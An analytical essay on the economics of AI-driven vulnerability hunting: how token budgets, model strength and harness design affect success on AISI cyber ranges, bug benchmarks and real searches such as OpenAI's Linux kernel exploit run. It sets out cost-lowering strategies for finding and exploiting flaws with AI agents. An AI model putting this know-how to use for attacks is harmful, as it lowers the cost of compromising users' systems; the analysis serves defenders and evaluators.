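A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency, and estimated each by regressing it on release date and task difficulty. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each release-date coefficient is the estimated change from April 2025 to April 2026. The results for a flag task of average difficulty were as follows.

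| Component | How they measured it | Coefficient | Change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whether at least two of five attempts solved the task | +0.488 | 49 percentage points more likely |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeeded, on tasks within reach | +0.218 | 22 percentage points higher |
| Efficiency | Logarithm (base 10) of output tokens per solution, on tasks within reach | −0.599 | About a quarter of the tokens |

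Gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks. On a task that the other models solved 20 percentage points less often than average, the estimated gain in reach rises from 49 points to 64, and the gain in reliability from 22 to 41. According to the regression equation, token savings were also larger on harder tasks, but the paper's appendix interprets the sign the opposite way.

The efficiency figure compares models on different sets of tasks, because newer models can solve more of them. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the coefficient shrank to −0.396, which means newer models used about 40% as many tokens. Those 27 tasks are the easy ones, so the reduction in tokens on a typical task is hard to narrow beyond a factor of 2.5 to 4.

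Reach and reliability are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least twice in five attempts about 26% of the time, while a model with a 50% chance will do so about 81% of the time. An improvement from 20% to 50% would count mostly as a gain in reach, although both models could solve the task. Older models may already have been able to solve some of the tasks that newer models "unlocked", but at a low success rate.

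On the flag tasks, newer models had steeper curves. The rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every later model had a steeper curve than every earlier one. If only efficiency had improved, the search model predicts that a newer model's curve would keep the same shape and move left by one or two doublings, provided every bug became easier to find by the same factor. Part of the steepening is automatic, because a curve that reaches a higher success rate at the same cap has usually risen faster. Even so, whichever side gets the newer model first seems to gain both a higher success rate at a given budget and a larger return on raising it.

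AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Is there a plateau?

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts with access to the network. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI's curves for this range flattened early for older models such as GPT-4o but climbed steeply after the first million tokens for the newest. In May 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the whole network in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and that no model had solved it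 before.

With only ten attempts per model, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if their true success rates were the same. GPT-5.5's three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI wrote alongside these results that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, tested the same version of Mythos Preview and found that it levelled off between 50 million and 100 million. I think the two statements conflict less than they seem to. AISI was describing recent models in general, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. The plateau for Mythos Preview is based on five runs. If two of those were unfinished at 50 million tokens, and each had a 30% chance of completing another step before 100 million, the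 curve would look flat about half the time. Progress can also resume after a plateau, as it did when the fuzzers on libxml2 found a new part of the program.

AISI says that the latest models scored even higher on the narrower flag tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens, but the published curves for The Last Ones stop at 100 million. I suspect a larger budget would turn some of Mythos Preview's failures there into successes, though the data would also fit a lasting plateau.

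The meaning of a plateau depends on why the agent stopped. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. More tokens or a better harness might help a model sustain a plan but do little to supply a missing skill. A curve also flattens when a model has few steps left to complete. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the most capable American models reached 28.5 of the 32 steps on average. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as nearly completing the simulation.

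AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

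Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. These figures show how much a cap would have mattered. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost more than the median, so with a limit of $168 per run its success rate would have been about 50% instead of 100%. (Even 12 out of 12 leaves some doubt, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage it one time in twenty.)

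### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens per task allows one attempt of that length or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a short one 5% of the time. As in the earlier example of 100 tasks, the result of 25 short attempts depends on whether the 5% is spread evenly across tasks or comes from a few tasks that the agent always solves.

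If it is spread evenly, 25 independent attempts solve

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%

of the tasks, which is far better than the long attempt. If the agent always solves the same few, 25 short attempts still solve 5%, and the long attempt is six times better. In between, suppose the agent has a one-in-six chance on 30% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is again 5%, and 25 attempts solve just under 30%, about the same as the long one.

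All three cases produce the same averages at 2 million and 50 million tokens, so the averages aren't enough to decide how to split a budget. That requires success rates for each task at each length of attempt. AISI's results on one long task are a small example of such data. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but failed at least one attempt at the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too, so the length of the attempt was evidently the constraint on that task.

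McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber tasks out of their comparison of long and short attempts. Of the benchmarks they used, the software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are perhaps as close to vulnerability research as the command-line tasks are. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts overtook a single long one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, and at 30 million they led by just 2.8 percentage points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, some of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) scored lower when the budget was split into ten attempts than when it was spent on one. AISI could apply the same method to its flag tasks, but with five attempts per task it could only compare one long attempt with up to five short ones.

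### How the tests differ from real attacks

In the cyber tests, the agent learned from the harness whether it had succeeded, but got no hints about partial progress. This feedback probably matters little for attacks, because the agent can see their results itself. But AISI expects weaker gains from compute where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, so these curves may not apply to repair, which is harder to check.

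The targets were also easier than many real ones. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated controls but, as Thesis9 explains, no security team watching and responding. A configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. However, the agents had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

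The absence of defenders affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. A failed attempt in a test only uses up tokens, but on a defended network it may also alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of ever succeeding can't exceed 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. The curve therefore levels off, however many attempts the attacker makes. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for vulnerabilities in a private copy of the software, where defenders can't see the failures.

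Irregular's FrontierCyber sets security objectives on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prescribed route for the agent. Some challenges require it to discover a new vulnerability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and that its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token. It also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6 Astra had solved the simulated network Zero Energy in every run that finished, so success on a simulated network is a poor guide to how much compute a hard real target would take.

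## Can a larger budget replace a stronger model?

In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that security had become a spending contest. To harden a system, defenders would have to spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers spend using them. Breunig based this on AISI's tests on a simulated network, The Last Ones, where models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. If more tokens always bring more exploits, the side with the larger budget wins regardless of cleverness.

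Proof of work determines who may add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. Computers called miners combine the block's data with an arbitrary number and put the result through a hash function, which turns any input into something that looks like a random number. A miner wins if the output falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so every guess has the same tiny chance, and a miner with twice the computing power wins about twice as often. If bug-hunting worked this way, a weak model would be like a slow miner, and its user could make up the difference by running it more.

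### What a run costs

Breunig put the cost of one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview at $12,500. That would be the cost if every token were an output token priced at $125 per million, the price Fort assumes for the model in *System Over Model*. But most of an agent's tokens are input, because the harness resends the conversation so far at each step, and providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed.

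In July 2026, AISI published prices for runs of this length in its report on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave no price for Mythos Preview, but according to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, it costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. At that rate, a run would cost about $425, so Breunig's figure was nearly 30 times too high.

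The correction makes attacks cheaper, which doesn't by itself weaken Breunig's argument. The differences between models are a bigger problem for it. With the same 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far through the network as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. Tokens from different models are therefore not interchangeable, so "more tokens" is not a well-defined way to win unless the model is specified.

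On easier work the cheap models were excellent value. AISI compared pairs of models on the tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, or about 45 times less. (These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.)

### Sanfilippo's objection

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. A hash search is bound to succeed eventually, but repeated runs of a model run out of meaningfully different paths through a program, and from then on the limit is the model's intelligence. A miner's chance of success per guess, p, is tiny but above zero. If a model can't understand a bug, its p is zero, so pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero for any k.

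Sanfilippo's example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. Recognising it means connecting a missing check, an integer overflow and a pointer that the code wrongly assumes is never null. He tried the open model GPT-OSS-120B on it. He reports that weak models flag the missing check or the overflow without understanding why the combination matters. Somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything, because they hallucinate less but still don't understand the bug.

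It is hard to tell a zero chance of success from a small one. Eight failures in eight attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. *Blind Spots* (2026), which studies small models on command-line tasks, uses the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to measure how many tasks a model can solve but doesn't solve reliably. More attempts help with those tasks. Tasks still unsolved after k attempts may need a larger budget, or may be beyond the model at any budget.

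### Small models on bugs that Mythos Preview found

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested small models on bugs that Anthropic had showcased. He gave each model the faulty function in isolation. For a flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing code, the prompt also explained that the data came from the network. All eight models found that flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. On a flaw in OpenBSD, GPT-OSS-120B described the whole chain of causes and Kimi K2 described most of it, while Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust.

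Fort and Sanfilippo thus disagree about the same model on the same bug. Fort graded the text of a single answer and did not test an attack based on it, so the model could have given the right elements without understanding how they worked together. In Fort's later check on the FreeBSD flaw, six models each examined the faulty function and its repaired version three times. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but only GPT-OSS-120B cleared the repaired version every time. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired version in all three runs, so their correct answers on the faulty version are weak evidence that they understood the flaw.

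Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps a model to be shown only the faulty function. Five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried each bug eight times with the whole file and eight times with just that function.

| Bug and standard | Whole file | Faulty function only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, naming all three causes | 0 of 40 attempts | 4 of 40, one of which concluded that the code was safe |
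| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 explaining the flaw as its main finding | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 explaining the flaw as its main finding | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Most of the difficulty of the FreeBSD bug was therefore in finding the place to look, and a budget can buy that by having a model look everywhere. The OpenBSD bug stayed hard even when the models had only one function to read. (Semgrep sells tools that narrow down where to look, so the result suits its business.)

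Fort's second experiment searched the whole FreeBSD kernel, using a simple scanner to run the very cheap GPT-5.4-nano over every source file, about 35,000 in all. Together with a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparison tests, this cost less than $100. On the 1,653-line file with the known FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4-nano found the flaw in two of three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in all three. With Semgrep's plain prompt, GPT-5.4 had succeeded in only two of eight runs. Fort's scanner first writes a briefing on each file, gives the model examples of common memory errors and reviews each finding several times. This probably explains part of the difference, though the samples are small and the scoring differed.

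The scan left hundreds of findings after this automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, so a real flaw ranked 200th would have been missed. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes a similar problem in another replication, where open models on a home graphics card found the target bug but raised so many false alarms that it was hard to pick out until the harness also checked whether an attacker could reach the code. Fort's scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered.

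In the searches Niels Provos describes in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), extra tokens made up for a moderately weaker model but not for a much weaker one. He ran a harness with Sonnet 4.6 on the faulty OpenBSD code, which he had committed in 1998. Sonnet identified the flaw by reading the code, but proving it took Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. Later searches found previously unknown flaws in other projects. A search took about 10 million tokens with either model, costing $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, at roughly the same cost as Sonnet. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow at all.

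### Four passes over 95 bugs

Two famous bugs are too few to show how often small models fail. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 flaws that AISLE's own AI system had first found in eight open-source projects. Ten small models each made four passes over every flaw, with and without a generated security briefing. The researchers again told the models where to look, giving them one to seven files per flaw, with a median total of 911 lines.

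The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws over four passes. Going from one pass to four added 12 to 20 flaws per model, or about 6 to 10 per doubling. A single pass missed about a third of the flaws the same model found in four. Much of a small model's apparent weakness was therefore unreliability, which a larger budget could fix by paying for more passes.

With the briefing, the ten models' forty passes together found 84 flaws and missed 11. Nine of those 11 were in C programs, where the evidence for a flaw is often spread over many functions. More passes might still find the missed flaws, since a flaw with a 1% chance of being found per pass would escape forty passes about two times in three. But at that rate, finding it would take 100 passes on average, and somebody would have to review the other findings from each pass. In this study, the models reported three to four distinct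 findings for each known flaw they found.

Buying variety worked better than buying repetition. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. This fits Sanfilippo's point that one model's paths run out, but it also gives the buyer a way around the limit, because another weak model has different blind spots. (AISLE built the benchmark, and a language model that nobody had audited judged the matches.)

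### Trading training for inference

Outside security, researchers have estimated how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to perform equally well. The main evidence is from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with the larger amount of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

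Those token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 10^1.16, so the exponent of 1.4 looks too high for this example, though it falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of a factor of 10 to 100 (an exponent of 1 to 2). The less trained model is also likely to be smaller and use less compute per token, which would lower the ratio further.

A larger token budget can make up for less training only up to a point. In every half-year of model releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. The rate at which extra tokens made up for less training also varied by task. GPT-OSS-120B, which had nine times the training compute of GPT-OSS-20B, gained about five times as much per extra token on the scientific programming test SciCode. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer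 service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla finds that larger models tend to have the advantage on harder tasks, which probably include finding subtle vulnerabilities.

An attacker pays only for tokens at the current price, not for training. A weaker model that needs 14 times as many tokens is still cheaper if each token costs less than a fourteenth as much. AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro was about a seventieth of its price for Opus. A price difference that large can make the weaker model much cheaper overall, provided that it can do the task.

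### Cheap guesses and expensive proofs

An operator can split the search between a cheap model and a stronger one, as *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads every source file and proposes possible memory errors. The harness removes duplicates and ranks the rest, and Sonnet 4.6 then tries to build inputs that trigger the most promising ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer detects an error when the harness reruns the input. Haiku's false guesses therefore use tokens but don't reach a maintainer.

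On seven projects that fuzzers had tested for five to eight years, Revelio found 19 new vulnerabilities for about $300, or $16 each. The average project cost $43, with $12 spent on Haiku to read the code and $31 on Sonnet to try to prove the vulnerabilities. Sonnet's tokens cost three times as much as Haiku's, so using Sonnet for both stages would have raised the average to about $67, assuming it used as many tokens as Haiku did for the reading. Wu and colleagues save money in a similar way by having each agent check one place in the code against one rule, a task narrow enough for a smaller model.

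Hou and colleagues also compared Revelio with coding agents that used stronger models, on 100 projects from the CyberGym benchmark. All the agents were told which file contained the known flaw.

| Agent and model | Vulnerabilities found | Known flaws found | Cost per vulnerability | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | 69% | $9.10 | $1,590 |
| Claude Code, mainly Opus 4.7 | 55 | 53% | $16.20 | $890 |
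| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39 | 39% | $8.96 | $350 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | 31 | 31% | $6.27 | $190 |

The paper calls the costs comparable, which is true of the cost per vulnerability for some of the agents. The last column multiplies that cost by the number of vulnerabilities found to give the total, and Revelio's total was almost twice Claude Code's and about eight times Sorcar's. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better harness from the effect of a larger budget. It does show that weaker models with larger budgets can beat stronger models that stop earlier.

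A second experiment better separates the effect of the harness from that of the model, because it used Sonnet 4.6 throughout. The model found six vulnerabilities at $16.74 each with a plain prompt and 14 at $8.43 each with the full harness, while total spending rose only from about $100 to $118. It found 11 when the prompt described the harness's procedure and asked it to list its hypotheses before testing them. The remaining gain came from software that forced the model to finish each stage before starting the next and to prove its claims.

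### The same model in different harnesses

The harness alone can make a large difference. In Lu and Chen's tests on ten tasks, OpenCode solved twice as many as Cybench's agent using the same model, for about a sixth of the cost. A third harness, EnIGMA, solved five tasks for $21.06. Cybench's agent and EnIGMA cut off old history when the conversation grows too long. Lu and Chen suggest that the agents then lost useful context and had to repeat their analysis, though the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

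Understanding code and working out how to trigger a flaw, which used about 60% of the tokens, also accounted for 68.7% of the obstacles in the 67 failed runs. Understanding code used most of those tokens but accounted for only 28.4% of the obstacles, while reasoning about triggers accounted for 40.3%. A harness that makes reading cheaper could therefore save a lot of money while leaving the most common cause of failure in place. That cause is close to what Sanfilippo describes, a model that has seen the relevant code but can't connect the conditions. (One researcher classified the obstacles alone, so the shares are approximate.)

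Add-ons meant to save money often failed to do so. Lu and Chen made 160 comparisons between an agent with one of four published methods and the same agent without it, and the method preserved a success at lower cost in only 39. One of the methods was Revelio's hypothesis-generation stage. With it, Codex solved ten tasks instead of eight but cost $24.75 instead of $21.43, while Cybench's agent solved two instead of five. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Lu and Chen's own tool, which records how input reaches a suspect operation, cut costs by 18.0% with Codex and 23.7% with OpenCode on 20 new tasks without lowering the success rate.

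A good harness helps weak models most. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. On a production codebase, the detailed prompt raised confirmed vulnerabilities per run from 13 to 25.5 for the small model Gemma-4-31B, and from 30.5 to 42 for the mid-range GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 found 80 with either prompt. Even with the detailed prompt, Gemma found less than a third as many as GPT-5.5.

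A harness works partly by making a model work longer. The detailed prompt without the map raised GLM-5.1's count from 30.5 to 71.5 vulnerabilities, but it also raised the cost of a run from about $13 to $71. Each additional vulnerability therefore cost about $1.40, compared with an average of 44 cents with the minimal prompt. One run of GPT-5.5 cost about $100, as much as 400 runs of Gemma at about 25 cents each. Nobody has tested whether those 400 runs would find as much, but every small model missed the same 11 flaws in HoF-Bench, which suggests that Gemma would still miss at least the hardest ones.

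### When the weaker model is the better buy

Whether to buy more attempts or a better model depends on the cost per success, including the cost of checking. If an attempt costs c, checking its result costs v and the attempt succeeds with probability p, the average success costs

(c + v) / p.

AISI's price per run was $85 for Opus and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a machine can check the result for almost nothing, DeepSeek is the better buy whenever its success rate is more than 1.4% of Opus's. If a person has to check a report from each attempt, at $50 per report, DeepSeek needs at least 38% of Opus's success rate. A sanitizer or a good filter in the harness can therefore help a cheap model more than a further price cut would.

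Even when results are easy to check, a cheaper model costs more per success if its success rate is lower by a larger factor than its price. In Anthropic's test of turning Firefox bugs into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so if attempts used similar numbers of tokens, each working exploit cost at least 14 times as much with Opus 4.6. A cheap model is therefore well suited to reading files for suspicious code, but building an exploit or finishing a long attack may cost less with the strongest model available.

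Whether a larger budget can replace a stronger model also depends on the goal. An attacker who will accept any flaw can use those that a cheaper, weaker model finds. A defender also has to worry about flaws that only a stronger model can find, and running the weaker model more times may never reveal them.

Breunig's rule is therefore most plausible when attackers and defenders use similar models and harnesses, on flaws that both can find and check. How much more a defender would then have to spend depends on how many of the same flaws the two sides find. If the attacker has a better model, outspending them may not work. On AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every one.

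## What priced searches of real software found

Benchmarks usually start from a known flaw, so their costs leave out much of the searching. An attacker or maintainer without that knowledge also pays for every search that finds nothing. A few organisations have searched production code for unknown flaws and published what they spent. The largest search is OpenAI's October 2026 run on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

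### What $1.2 million bought

The run used GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as a variant of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security work. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown. The agents first chose 5,034 areas of the kernel to examine, containing 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the code. They reported 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. They then wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors, reproducing 1,724 of the flaws in 30 hours.

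Next, the agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into attacks. They produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information from the kernel and 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. Some exploits relied on the same flaw. After OpenAI removed these duplicates, 948 distinct vulnerabilities remained, and the agents drafted patches for them. The whole run cost $1,213,430.

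| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage | Total cost divided by number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | $1,038 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with a root exploit | 948 | 81.1% | $1,280 |

The last column divides the cost of the whole run by the number left at each stage, so it doesn't give the price of any single stage. A buyer who wanted only a list of possible flaws would have paid less than $526 for each, because the total also covers reproduction, exploits and patches. The column does show how much the price depends on what the buyer counts, since the same total works out to 2.4 times as much per distinct, exploitable vulnerability as per possible flaw.

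A larger budget would have helped at some stages more than others. Antipov reports that the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to reproduce the other 584 possible flaws, so some may be real, and more compute might have confirmed them. The 221 duplicate exploits would be duplicates at any budget. The 1,724 reproduced flaws probably include duplicates as well, so the share that proved exploitable is closer to 68% than to 55% (948 of 1,724).

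Root access is easy to confirm, but it doesn't show which flaw the exploit used. OpenAI tightened its checks after finding that 20 of 200 successful exploits in one early run had used a different flaw from the one assigned. An unnoticed error of that size could have inflated the number of vulnerabilities by about a tenth. The $1.2 million presumably excludes the cost of that early run, as well as the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings.

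Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the 948 were under public discussion. The count was 299 by the end of the ten-day project, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) attributes part of this to the kernel developers' independent work. If none of those 299 had been new, each new vulnerability would have cost about $1,870.

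OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, contests that pay researchers for working exploits. Antipov reports that the 948 exploits would earn $18.9 million to $66.3 million at those rates, or about $20,000 to $70,000 each, which is 16 to 55 times the compute cost. Nobody could sell 948 kernel exploits at those prices, because a contest buys only a few and a glut would lower the price. But the prizes are a rough guide to what it took to get a skilled person to do this work, so the gap suggests that compute is now far cheaper than the labour it replaces.

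Attackers would still need another way in first, because these exploits work only for somebody who already has an account on the machine or has broken into one. Also, few attackers could buy the search at this price, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and, according to EconoTimes, initially offered it only to selected customers.

### What the next exploit would have cost

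A single run gives one point on the curve of returns to spending, and very different curves could pass through that point. The run cost about 43 cents per line of code, or $241 per area, and found about one distinct exploitable vulnerability for every five areas. If the rest of the kernel had vulnerabilities at the same rate, spending another $1.2 million on untouched areas would find 948 more at $1,280 each. Searching the remaining 93% of the kernel would cost about $16 million. The agents presumably chose the most promising areas first, so the yield elsewhere is probably lower.

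Searching the same areas again would find far fewer vulnerabilities. Suppose, as in the search model, that the difficulty of the flaws is spread evenly on a log scale, and that the easiest costs $100 on average to find and exploit. Finding 948 for $1.2 million then implies that each doubling of the budget adds about 66, so spending another $1.2 million would have found only about 66 more. The next exploit would have cost about $12,800, ten times the average for the first 948.

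Both cases fit the published total. OpenAI could help distinguish between them by plotting the vulnerabilities found against the money spent during the run, or by searching some of the areas again.

The average price matters more to attackers than to maintainers, because an attacker who needs one local exploit can stop at the first, while a maintainer who stops there leaves users exposed to the other 947. If the flaws are spread fairly evenly over the areas, and a small search costs as much per area as a large one, the first exploit would cost about $1,280 on average, and less if the attacker skips the patches.

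### Why the successful run is not the price

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times for just under $20,000 in total, or about $20 per run. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, so the price of finding that bug depends heavily on whether the other runs are counted. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw the most critical they found in OpenBSD. It lets anyone who can connect to a machine crash it remotely.

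If every run had the same chance of finding this flaw, one success in a thousand runs would put the expected cost of finding it at $20,000. But a single success is consistent with a true chance per run anywhere from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the expected cost could be as low as $3,600 or as high as $790,000.

The runs had different chances of finding the flaw because the harness sent agents to different files. An agent assigned to an unrelated file had almost no chance, while one assigned to the right file may have had a good chance. Repeating the successful run might therefore cost little. Most of the $20,000 went to searching other places, an expense that disappears once the location is known. Semgrep's test on the FreeBSD flaw also showed how much easier the task is when a model is told where to look.

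The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40 others, the average finding cost about $490. A maintainer who wants to fix everything can reasonably use that average. An attacker who only wants to crash OpenBSD machines should count the whole $20,000, because the same search produced all the findings and the cost of this one can't be separated out.

Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost a similar amount, roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs, and found several important vulnerabilities. The one that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail had gone undetected for 16 years, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. They think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The average cost per vulnerability in a search can therefore be much lower than the average cost per useful exploit.

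Announcements often give only the time or cost of the successful run. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that a language model in Xint Code, a commercial tool for finding vulnerabilities, led to the discovery of a serious kernel flaw after "about an hour". The resulting exploit gives root access on many versions of Linux. Like the $50 for Anthropic's run, that hour covers only the successful run. The total would include every hour that the tool spent on code where it found nothing.

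*The falling cost of a hack*, also from Xint, describes a test of whether seven generally available models could find a critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaw was not in their training data. At first, the best model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. These prices have the same limitation as the company's previous one, because Xint knew that the flaw was there. An attacker who had to search 500 similar places to reach one such flaw would pay about $2,100 at $4.24 each, not counting the cost of checking false alarms.

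### Hits, misses and false alarms in a hundred runs

In 2025, Sean Heelan tested how often OpenAI's o3 model would find a flaw he had already found in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was in how ksmbd handled one kind of login. He repeated the search and published the failures in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which helps show whether o3 found the flaw reliably or by luck.

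Heelan used no harness and gave the model no tools. He supplied about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens, which contained everything needed to understand the flaw. He asked for use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released, and told the model to prefer reporting nothing to reporting a false alarm. Of 100 runs, 8 found the flaw and 66 reported no bug. Heelan also counted 28 false alarms. (The numbers add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

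At an 8% success rate per run, nine runs have a better than even chance of finding the flaw, and 28 runs have a 90% chance. False alarms add to the cost. The 100 runs produced 36 reports that somebody had to read, or 4.5 for every correct one. At $50 to check a report, the price used earlier to compare cheap and expensive models, checking would add $225 to the cost of each correct report.

Heelan then supplied the code for all the commands that ksmbd handles, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. Only one run in 100 found the original flaw. The input was less than four times as long, but the input tokens used per success rose about thirtyfold, from 340,000 to 10 million. Splitting the code into overlapping pieces of the original size would therefore be cheaper if fewer than about 30 pieces covered it all. That estimate rests on a single success. The data are also consistent with a true success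 rate of 5% for the longer input, in which case splitting would be cheaper only with fewer than about six pieces.

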